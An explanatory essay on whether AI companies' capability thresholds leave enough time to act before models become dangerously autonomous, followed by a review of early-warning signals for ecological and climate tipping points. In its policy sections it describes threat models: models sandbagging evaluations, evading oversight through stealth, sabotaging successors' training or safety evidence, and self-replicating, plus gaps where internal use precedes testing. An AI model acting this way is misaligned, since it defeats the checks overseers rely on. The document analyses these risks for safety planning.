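# Can Capability Thresholds Give Enough Warning Before AI Systems Become Dangerously Autonomous?

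## What do capability thresholds promise, and what counts as enough warning?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer says its model will need stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish these thresholds in documents with names like "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". These documents are threshold policies, plans that tie safeguards, or a pause in the work, to what a model can do. Most cover cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Many also cover dangerous autonomy, the ability of an AI system to cause grave harm with little human direction. The timing of the warning matters a great deal for autonomy, because a system that reaches the threshold may already be in use inside the company.

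The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, describes alternatives to measuring a model's abilities. A developer can measure the computation used in training, which is easy but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms let smaller models do more. It can also set a maximum probability of harm, as aviation regulators do for each flight hour. That comes closest to what people care about, but nobody yet has the data to estimate that probability for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and the most common choice. The Forum also notes that some of these risks take "significant resources and lead-time" to address before a model's release, so a threshold that leaves no time for that work doesn't give enough warning.

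### The if and the then

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the plainest examples of capability thresholds that any company has published. OpenAI tracks several abilities, including AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have security controls of a stated standard. A model reaches the Critical level if it can do AI research and development entirely by itself, and OpenAI will then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

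In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet said what safeguards it would require at Critical, its upper threshold, so its commitment there was to stop and work them out. The company added that its investments in safety research and security must be well advanced by the time a model reaches High, because it will need them in place at Critical.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the structure in general terms, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer chooses a measure of risk and a measure of control, and pairs a level of one with a level of the other. If the risk measure reaches its level, the control measure must already have reached the paired level, or the developer should pause.

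At least one model has reached such a threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level, and required stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came near the threshold. A developer may therefore revise its rules while a model is approaching a threshold.

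### Who has made these promises

METR, an organisation that studies and tests for dangerous AI abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its policy that September. The policy matched levels of ability to required safeguards, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds and eight stated conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories, including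 Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not yet published a policy. The policies also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone.

The law now requires some of this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with both.

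These laws rely on what companies write in their own frameworks, so the wording matters a great deal. In California, a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation remains unclear. When the same team scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria, the results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Commitments were often so vague that an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept them. The scores measure only what the documents commit a company to, and a company may do more or less than that in practice.

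### What the policies mean by autonomy

Companies use different names for the dangers of autonomy, but three forms recur.

One is acting for long periods without supervision. OpenAI describes a model that can carry out enough actions in sequence to complete, say, a serious cyberattack without human direction. Microsoft's version, which METR quotes, starts at several days' worth of general human work. Self-replication is the extreme case. Magic, a company that builds coding models, imagines a model with access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If someone told it to, this model could keep itself running on the proceeds of cybercrime and pay for any number of copies. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and self-replication only as research categories, which means it studies them but has set no High or Critical level for either.

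Sabotage from inside an organisation is a different worry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and subterfuge to make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) approaches the same danger through situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of the setting a model runs in) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches Google's threshold when, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

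Because Anthropic's version depends on reliance and access as well as skill, a company could cross the line without training a new model, just by giving its current one more to do. A test of the model alone would not detect the change. A model capable of this sort of sabotage might also undermine the test. OpenAI has a category for that too, "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently under evaluation than in real use.

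The remaining form is the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its expected rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold. At double the rate, one year brings two years of growth, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

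The companies worry that automated research would make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone had prepared for it. It is an unusual item on a list of dangers because faster research harms nobody directly.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

If an alarm sounds and the danger follows, that is a hit. If nothing follows, it is a false alarm. A missed transition is a danger that arrives without warning. The word "transition" comes from the study of critical transitions, which are abrupt shifts of a system into a different state once it passes a tipping point. Scientists in that field look for signs such as critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the tipping point. The terms "hit", "false alarm" and "missed transition" apply whether or not AI abilities arrive abruptly in this sense.

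Reducing either error increases the other. A company that sets its threshold at a lower level of ability will miss fewer dangerous models, but it will spend more money and patience on safeguards for models that turn out to be harmless. Waiting for firm evidence saves that expense but raises the risk of missing a dangerous model.

A leading indicator changes before the event of concern, while a lagging indicator changes only after the event has begun. OpenAI lists one of each for its Critical level of self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a measured acceleration, sustained for several months, in which a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks.

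The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that waiting for that acceleration would allow roughly three years' worth of progress before the threshold gives a warning. At five times the old pace, seven months would produce as much progress as 35 months did before. "Several months" might mean fewer than seven, but even three would produce 15 months' worth.

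Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the danger in question, so a policy has to specify that danger. For example, a superhuman research agent arrives before the acceleration it causes, but its arrival gives no warning if the danger is that such an agent exists at all.

### When a correct alarm comes too late

A hit can still be useless. Warning time is the time between the alarm and the arrival of the danger. Response time is the time a company needs, once the alarm has sounded, to decide on safeguards and put them in place. A warning suffices when the warning time is longer than the response time, with the delays of testing and deciding counted in. The delay of deciding is part of the response. The delay of testing is easier to overlook, because it uses up time before anybody knows that the clock has started: a model may cross the threshold months before the next test finds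 it out. Counting from the crossing, the condition is:

time from threshold to danger > testing delay + deciding delay + time to build the safeguards

In a hypothetical case, a company tests its model in month 0 and finds nothing. A second test in month 6 triggers an alarm. Managers decide what to do in month 7, and the safeguards take eight months to build, so they are ready in month 15. The danger arrives in month 12. The company needed nine months of warning and had six, so its safeguards are three months late even though the alarm was correct.

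How much of this was due to the testing schedule depends on when the model crossed the threshold. If it crossed in month 1, a test that day would have given eleven months of warning, and the safeguards would have been ready two months early. If it crossed in month 5, the safeguards would have been two months late even with a test that day, so more frequent testing would not have given enough warning.

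The invented intervals are plausible. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. Tests may well run more often than reports appear, and Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Eight months may be too optimistic for building safeguards. Google warns that it may settle on specific safeguards only once a model reaches the relevant level. For loss of control, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies listed open research directions rather than safeguards, and nobody can predict with much confidence when such research will finish.

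A company can gain warning time by pausing development, which is a strength of policies that include a pause. If it stops in month 7, and the danger would have come only from further training, the danger does not arrive in month 12. A pause fails if the model already in use is the dangerous one, as it could be with sabotage, or if a competitor reaches the same ability in month 12 anyway. Anthropic gave the risk from competitors as its reason for revising its policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, careless ones could take the lead. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival is close behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed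 a starting point for shared safety standards. Without such standards, a pause gives more warning time mainly when the company is well ahead.

In a real case, unlike the invented one, nobody would know in month 6 that the danger will arrive in month 12. A company can shorten its testing interval and rehearse its decisions, but it can only guess when the danger will arrive, and it would be wise to check whether it could respond by the early end of that guess. This uncertainty is why developers deliberately leave a safety buffer, a gap between the capability level that sets off the alarm and the level they think is dangerous.

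## How do the policies try to leave time to act?

A safety buffer gives warning only if someone tests the model while its abilities are within the buffer, so a smaller buffer requires more frequent tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, specified both the buffer size and the testing schedule numerically.

### What a sixfold buffer buys

Anthropic's tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The company also had to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after a set number of months. Anthropic set a time limit because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) can make a model more capable without a larger training run. According to the changelog in its current policy, the limit was three months at first and six from October 2024.

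Turning a buffer into months requires a rate of growth. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. The number of months it takes to use up a buffer is then:

12 × log(buffer) ÷ log(yearly growth)

For a sixfold buffer and ninefold growth, that comes to 12 × 0.778 ÷ 0.954, or 9.8 months.

A company gets all 9.8 months of warning only if it tests continuously. Suppose a model falls just short of the alarm level on one test, and the company doesn't test again until effective compute has quadrupled. The model is then only 1.5-fold growth (6 ÷ 4) away from the danger level, which takes 2.2 months at ninefold growth a year. The average warning is six months if the model is equally likely to cross the alarm level at any time between tests, but the buffer is meant to cover the worst case.

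Requiring a test at least every three or six months lengthens the warning in the unlucky case, because effective compute takes 7.6 months to quadruple at this pace. The table shows how many months of warning a sixfold buffer would guarantee under each schedule, with a test at whichever limit comes first.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Continuous testing | Test at fourfold growth only | Fourfold growth or three months | Fourfold growth or six months |
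|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 81-fold | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The lower row uses the doubled pace of progress that Anthropic gives as an example in its definition of automated AI research. Choosing a buffer for this danger is hard because the automation speeds up progress, which shortens the buffer. A company that chose its buffer before progress sped up would have half as many months to act as it had planned.

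All these figures assume smooth growth, but companies train models one at a time. If the next model uses eight times as much effective compute as the last, it can pass a sixfold buffer unless the company tests it partway through training.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In its running log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says its October 2024 review of the policy's first year found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. A test can show that the current model fails at a task, but the buffer depends on whether a model with six times the effective compute would fail too. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative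 predictions later.

The review also found that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. For example, they didn't let the model reason step by step or take the best of several attempts. The delay hardly matters, but weak elicitation makes a model look further from the threshold than it is, which uses up part of the buffer without anyone noticing. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and doubled the interval. That change may have been worthwhile, but without a stated buffer, nobody outside the company can work out whether better tests made up for the extra months between them.

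The 2024 policy replaced the buffer with a requirement that Anthropic show a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, including informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4. This means safeguards apply earlier when the evidence is unclear, but how much earlier depends on when the evidence becomes unclear, which nobody can fix in advance.

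For autonomy, Anthropic also turned an old threshold into a checkpoint. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without help. Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first set, didn't justify those safeguards, and from 2024 they would prompt further testing and faster preparation instead. A false alarm at a checkpoint is much less disruptive for a company than one that requires it to install safeguards, so the company can set the checkpoint low.

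Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has relied on its Risk Reports. Each must discuss whether the company's models have crossed the relevant thresholds and how the company will keep monitoring the risks. Since July, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The reports give outsiders a much fuller account of the danger than a single number would, but they don't commit Anthropic to raising an alarm at a set point before its models become dangerous. In its threshold for automated research, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards.

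### Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each level, Google sets an alert threshold, which may combine test results with expert judgement. The tests, called "early warning evaluations", cover specific dangerous scenarios. The model has tools and extra computing power during these tests so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it.

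An alert threshold should flag a model that might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. This fits the arithmetic above, since the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be at least as wide as the progress possible between tests. But this approach covers only the testing delay, not the time Google needs to choose and build safeguards.

Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if models improve faster than its buffer allows for. It may also update a threshold after a model reaches it, if Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. Some rule like this is necessary, because staff soon ignore repeated false alarms. But it leaves the decision to the company that would otherwise have to pay for the safeguards, and Google doesn't publish a figure for its buffer that outsiders could use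 to check that decision.

A model reaches one of Google's two critical levels for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially beyond historical rates. The acceleration has already happened by then, so any warning has to come from the lower alert threshold. Google may also use information about how much its own research has sped up, because it reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into automating AI research than it does.

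Google DeepMind (2025) had already said that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added a lower set of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other is its threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google will periodically assess the risk of misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), including in high-risk uses inside the company. If Google finds the risk from those internal uses unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. So Google's rules on autonomy can take effect before a model is able to automate research. The early warning tests also measure how close a model is to a tracked level, but Google defines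 alert thresholds only for critical levels.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses two full thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. A company that has built safeguards for High should have less to do when a model approaches Critical.

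How well this works depends on what OpenAI must do when a model reaches the High threshold, which varies by category. For biological and chemical weapons, it must have security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against a misaligned model before using it widely within the company. For self-improvement, the category closest to dangerous autonomy, the only specific requirement is security controls, which make the model harder to steal but do little about what it might do when OpenAI uses it.

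OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can ask for a "deep dive" by human experts or outside evaluators. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. This is a sensible way to shorten the response time, because the company can build safeguards while it tests the model. But OpenAI doesn't say how far the High threshold is below the Critical one, in compute or in months, so nobody can calculate how much warning the lower threshold gives.

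Cybersecurity provides some evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, and in May 2026 it still called that framework the foundation of its approach. Then, on 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra.

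OpenAI took precautions before it was certain they were needed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The precaution gained a little over three weeks between the first alarm and the formal finding on 1 September, but the alarm came before OpenAI had revised its framework.

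### Smaller steps towards the danger

Two levels leave a wide gap between them. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a finer scale. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wants developers to look for precursors, the simpler abilities that a dangerous one requires. For example, a model that can't edit code can't plant a flaw in the code that trains its successor. Apollo would arrange these precursors in zones leading up to a "red line", attach a company's commitments to them, and have developers report each one to government AI institutes as soon as they find it.

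If a dangerous capability requires a precursor ability, the lack of that precursor is strong evidence of safety, but its presence is much weaker evidence of danger. The model may lack several other precursors, and nobody knows how long they will take to appear. Setting ten thresholds instead of two gives more warnings, but if a new model crosses four at once, those warnings come together and the company gains no time. A model might also become dangerous without the precursor, in which case testing for it would give no warning.

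METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, relies mainly on the stronger inference. Testers look for tasks that seem to be prerequisites for a dangerous ability and check that the model can't do them even after a determined effort. Before that, the template uses cheap, simple benchmarks with "pre-hazard thresholds" set well below the scores of human experts and leading models. A model that crosses one of these thresholds has to go through the more expensive tests.

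METR's design also addresses the risk that a model's capabilities could jump past the buffer. Before scaling up its leading model, a developer must argue in writing that the next round of training won't carry the model past a threshold without the necessary safeguards, and an outside body must approve the argument. Of these designs, only METR's routinely puts the main check before training. But the argument rests partly on extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it couldn't do that with confidence.

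### What has to happen before what

The table compares the three main policies. For OpenAI it shows the framework of April 2025, not the extra measures that followed Astra.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test or assessment | A report every three to six months; a significantly more capable release; a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | The first external release of a new frontier model; a later version with a large enough gain in ability | A planned release of a frontier model; an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier; a forecast of severe risk during development |
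| What triggers action | A threshold calls for a strong safety argument, which Anthropic aims to provide but doesn't guarantee | An alert threshold leads to a response plan; a tracked or critical level leads to safeguards | High or Critical; preparation starts when a model looks likely to reach either |
| Must action come before further training? | Only in certain competitive situations, such as a clear lead | Adequate security only | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
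| Before internal use? | On the same conditions; otherwise an analysis within 30 days of the finding | Yes, for high-risk uses at the stealth and AI research levels | At High, for large-scale use of models with cyber abilities; at Critical, yes |
| Before release? | On the same conditions; otherwise a published analysis | Yes | Yes, though self-improvement at High specifically requires only security controls |

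The strictest requirements are mostly in the bottom row, which makes sense for misuse. Unless someone steals the model, a terrorist can't ask it for help before the company releases it, so a test just before release comes before the danger.

Sabotage and automated research can begin long before a model is released. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, lets its staff use it from February and tests it for release in June. If the model can sabotage the company's research, it has four months to do so before the test. If the company never releases the model, it never runs the test. In these cases, a safety buffer helps only if tests on a previous, weaker model have already triggered a warning.

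Google's rules have a version of this gap. A model at the stealth level needs approval before high-risk internal use, but the full assessment that would show it has reached that level is due only before the first external release. Google says it examines models throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well find out sooner, but it hasn't committed to doing so. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a big enough advance.

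Anthropic's policy covers internal models too, including at least any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. However, its 30-day period starts only when the company finds that a model poses significantly greater risks, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then. Risk Reports also review past decisions to start using such models between reports, which helps hold the company to account but comes too late to serve as a warning.

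Even testing can expose a company to the danger, because a test of cyber abilities has to let the model use tools, and a model with strong abilities could use them on the company's own network. In August 2026, after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. It had mainly monitored internal use and its most advanced reinforcement learning, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

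OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Because it responds only to what a model does, it can stop an attack in progress but gives little notice that a model has become capable of one.

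OpenAI has also begun to place requirements earlier in a model's development. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would then have to judge from a partly trained model what capabilities the rest of the run will add.

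## How can a system show that a tipping point is near?

Ecologists and climate scientists have long had to judge how close a system is to a threshold they can't see. A fish population can collapse, or dry grassland turn to desert, after years in which little seemed to change. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that such shifts are hard to predict because the state of the system may hardly change beforehand, and because models of complex systems are rarely accurate enough to locate the threshold. The review describes how to get round both problems by watching how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances.

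### A ball in a valley

A system with a tipping point is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a ridge on one side and a deeper valley beyond it. The ball's position represents the state of the system, such as the number of fish in a lake. Random disturbances like bad weather or disease push the ball a little way up the slope, and it rolls back to its equilibrium at the bottom.

Suppose outside conditions slowly get worse, for example because people catch more fish each year. The ball stays near the bottom of its valley, so someone who watched only its average position would notice little. But the valley grows shallower, and on gentler slopes the ball takes longer to roll back after each push, which is called critical slowing down. Eventually the valley floor and the ridge meet, the valley disappears, and the ball rolls into the next one. Undoing the last small change won't bring it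 back, because it now sits at the bottom of a different valley.

Mathematicians call the point where the floor and the ridge meet a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Scheffer and colleagues explain that critical slowing down occurs in any continuous model that approaches a fold. The method is attractive mainly because this generality means it might work for a fishery or an ice sheet whose workings nobody fully understands. In the models they reviewed, the slowing typically began far from the tipping point.

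A big enough push can also knock the ball over the ridge while the valley is still deep. In that case, the ball's recovery from smaller pushes doesn't slow down beforehand.

### The mathematics of slowing down

Close to its equilibrium, a system of this kind approximately follows the equation

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from equilibrium, λ is the recovery rate, and σ dW stands for random disturbances of strength σ. The pull back towards equilibrium is proportional to the distance, so after a single push the distance shrinks as exp(−λt).

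Researchers can estimate λ from the autocorrelation and variance of the system's state. Autocorrelation measures how closely the state resembles its own state a time Δt earlier. Here it equals exp(−λΔt), the share of a disturbance that remains after that time. Variance is the average squared distance from equilibrium. In each short interval dt, disturbances add σ² dt to the variance and recovery removes 2λ dt times its current value, so it settles at σ²/(2λ). If recovery is slow, the effects of old disturbances are still there when new ones arrive, so the fluctuations are larger.

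The simplest equation with a disappearing valley is

dx/dt = μ − x²

The number μ represents outside conditions, and the tipping point is at μ = 0. When μ is positive, the valley floor is at x = √μ and the top of the ridge is at x = −√μ. If the system is a small distance y from the floor, then x = √μ + y and the equation becomes dy/dt = −2√μ y − y². Because y is small, y² is negligible, so the recovery rate is λ = 2√μ.

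The table follows μ towards the tipping point, with Δt = 1. The height of the ridge above the valley floor is (4/3)μ^(3/2).

| μ | Recovery rate λ | Autocorrelation | Variance | Height of the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25σ² | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5σ² | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5σ² | 0.0013 |

Variance grows tenfold overall, while the ridge becomes a thousand times lower. A random push may therefore carry the system over the ridge before μ reaches zero.

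Most of the change in the signal comes late. Suppose μ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 days. By day 750, μ is 0.25 and the variance has only doubled. By day 990, the variance has grown another fivefold. The system then takes five days to recover about two thirds of the way from a disturbance, and only ten days remain before the tipping point, so an observer could hardly collect enough data to confirm the rise.

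The formulas are also least reliable at that stage. They assume that conditions stay nearly constant while the system settles, but a real system keeps drifting towards its tipping point. *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (2016) analyses the systematic errors this drift causes.

In principle, someone who knew λ precisely could predict the date of the tipping point. Since λ² = 4μ, in this example λ² falls in a straight line from 4 on day 0 to 1 on day 750, and the line reaches zero on day 1,000. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) assumes a similarly steady approach to estimate the date of a tipping point in the Atlantic's system of currents. But if conditions start to change faster, the tipping point comes sooner, and real estimates of λ are far from precise.

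Scheffer explained in *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008) that the length of the warning depends on how fast the system normally changes. For an epileptic seizure, the warning might come hours ahead. For the climate, the slowing shows that a critical point is ahead, but "it is difficult in practice to say how close that point is".

### Getting a signal out of a record

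Real records contain slow trends unrelated to recovery. A steady rise in temperature, for instance, makes neighbouring measurements more alike, which inflates the autocorrelation. Researchers therefore first detrend the record by fitting a smooth curve to it and subtracting that curve.

They then compute the autocorrelation or variance within a window, such as the first half of the record, and move the window forward one step at a time. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, point out that a short window gives very uncertain estimates, while a long one mixes data from times when the system behaved differently.

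The result is a series of estimates, and a statistic called Kendall's tau measures how consistently they rise. Across all pairs of estimates, tau is the number in which the later estimate is higher minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means every later estimate is higher than every earlier one, 0.8 means the later estimate is higher in nine pairs out of ten, and 0 means there is no overall trend.

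Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the estimates can drift upwards for a long time by chance. To allow for this, researchers generate artificial records that resemble the real one but have no approaching tipping point, and count how often these produce a tau at least as high.

That procedure suits a record whose outcome is already known. For a live alarm, Lehnertz (2024) describes a simpler rule in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions*. The alarm sounds when the indicator moves more than two standard deviations from its earlier average, perhaps for several windows in a row. Lehnertz also advises researchers to choose their settings in advance and keep them fixed, since adjusting them for each window could itself create a trend.

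Analysis settings affect the results, so *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) compares different detrending methods, window lengths and filters on three past climate records and three models. Some signals persisted across the different settings, including one before an abrupt warming.

Flickering is another possible signal, alongside autocorrelation and variance. Near a tipping point, strong disturbances can push a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) cites a shallow lake that flickered between clear and murky water years before it changed permanently. Flickering is easier to recognise than a small rise in autocorrelation, but by then the system is already at times in the state that people want to avoid.

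### Evidence from past climates, water fleas and a lake

The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues combined the theory with early evidence from several fields. In one of its simulations, the standard deviation of a harvested population was 0.016 far from collapse and 0.091 close to it, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90. Controlled experiments with lasers and squid nerve fibres had already confirmed critical slowing down in physical systems, but it was still unclear whether anyone could detect it in something as complicated as an ecosystem or the climate.

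In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) looked for this slowing in geological records of eight abrupt shifts. The oldest was the end of the warm "greenhouse" Earth 34 million years ago, and the most recent was the change of North Africa from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago. They used only data from before each shift, with a window half as long as the record.

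Autocorrelation rose before all eight climate shifts. The trend was strongest before the end of the greenhouse Earth (tau = 0.83), followed by the end of the last glaciation (0.80) and the end of the Younger Dryas, a later relapse into cold (0.69). The other five ranged from 0.17 to 0.59. Dakos and colleagues compared each result with 1,000 artificial records and concluded that about half of the trends could easily be due to chance, but the probability of finding the whole set by chance was below 0.003.

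This is good evidence that slowing down preceded at least some of the shifts, and the three strongest trends came from the most detailed records. But every record in the sample ended in a shift, so the sample can't show how often autocorrelation rises when no shift follows, which a forecaster also needs to know.

An experiment can show, at least in part, that a tipping point is near, because it can include a comparison group. In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) reduced the food supply of laboratory water flea populations until they could no longer sustain themselves. Four indicators gave evidence of the approaching threshold as early as 110 days ahead, or about eight generations. The signals were harder to read without the comparison group, because the populations had also been fluctuating before their food began to run short.

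The water flea experiment confirmed that recovery slows before a threshold, but Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that the threshold wasn't a fold. As food ran short, the population's equilibrium size declined smoothly to zero, without a sudden jump to another state. Later laboratory studies of yeast and cyanobacteria, which they also review, found slower recovery near what appear to be true folds.

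*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that pushed a whole lake past a tipping point. At first, small fish that eat tiny floating animals dominated the lake, and it held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and two groups of 15 in the summer of 2009. They expected the bass to reduce the number of small fish, so that larger floating animals could spread and eat the algae. They used a nearby lake, where bass already dominated, for comparison.

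Floating sensors recorded chlorophyll, a measure of algae, every five minutes. The researchers calculated variance, recovery rate and other indicators from daily measurements over the previous 28 days. In the summer of 2009, the variance in the altered lake rose well above that in the reference lake, the recovery rate fell close to zero, and the autocorrelation came close to one. By about mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of algae. The signals appeared more than a year before the transition was complete.

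The food web was already reorganising when that year of warning began, so the signals came before the end of the transition but perhaps after its start. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that they didn't test whether anyone could have used the warning to reverse the change. Still, the signals appeared in a real ecosystem, with weather, young fish and other complications that simple models leave out, and the reference lake makes it unlikely that a regional event produced them.

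### What the method needs

Carpenter and colleagues designed their experiment to give the method "ideal conditions". Other uses of the method, including any for AI, have to meet much the same conditions.

The formulas above apply only to a system with a stable equilibrium, because a system with no resting state to return to has no recovery rate to measure. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a chaotic animal population in which variance falls before a collapse, so someone watching for a rise would mistake the fall for a sign of safety.

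Outside conditions must also change slowly. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, describe a separation of time scales in which disturbances are much faster than the recovery, and the recovery is much faster than the change in conditions. In the lake experiment, plankton responded within days or weeks, while the researchers added bass over two summers. But when the study of the eight past shifts came out, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) cautioned that humans are now changing the climate too fast to produce records long enough for the method, at least for the climate as a whole.

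Small random disturbances are also necessary, because we can't tell how steep the valley is unless something pushes the ball. They should be too weak to knock the system over the ridge, and their strength, σ, should stay roughly constant. If σ doubles, the variance quadruples even though the valley hasn't changed.

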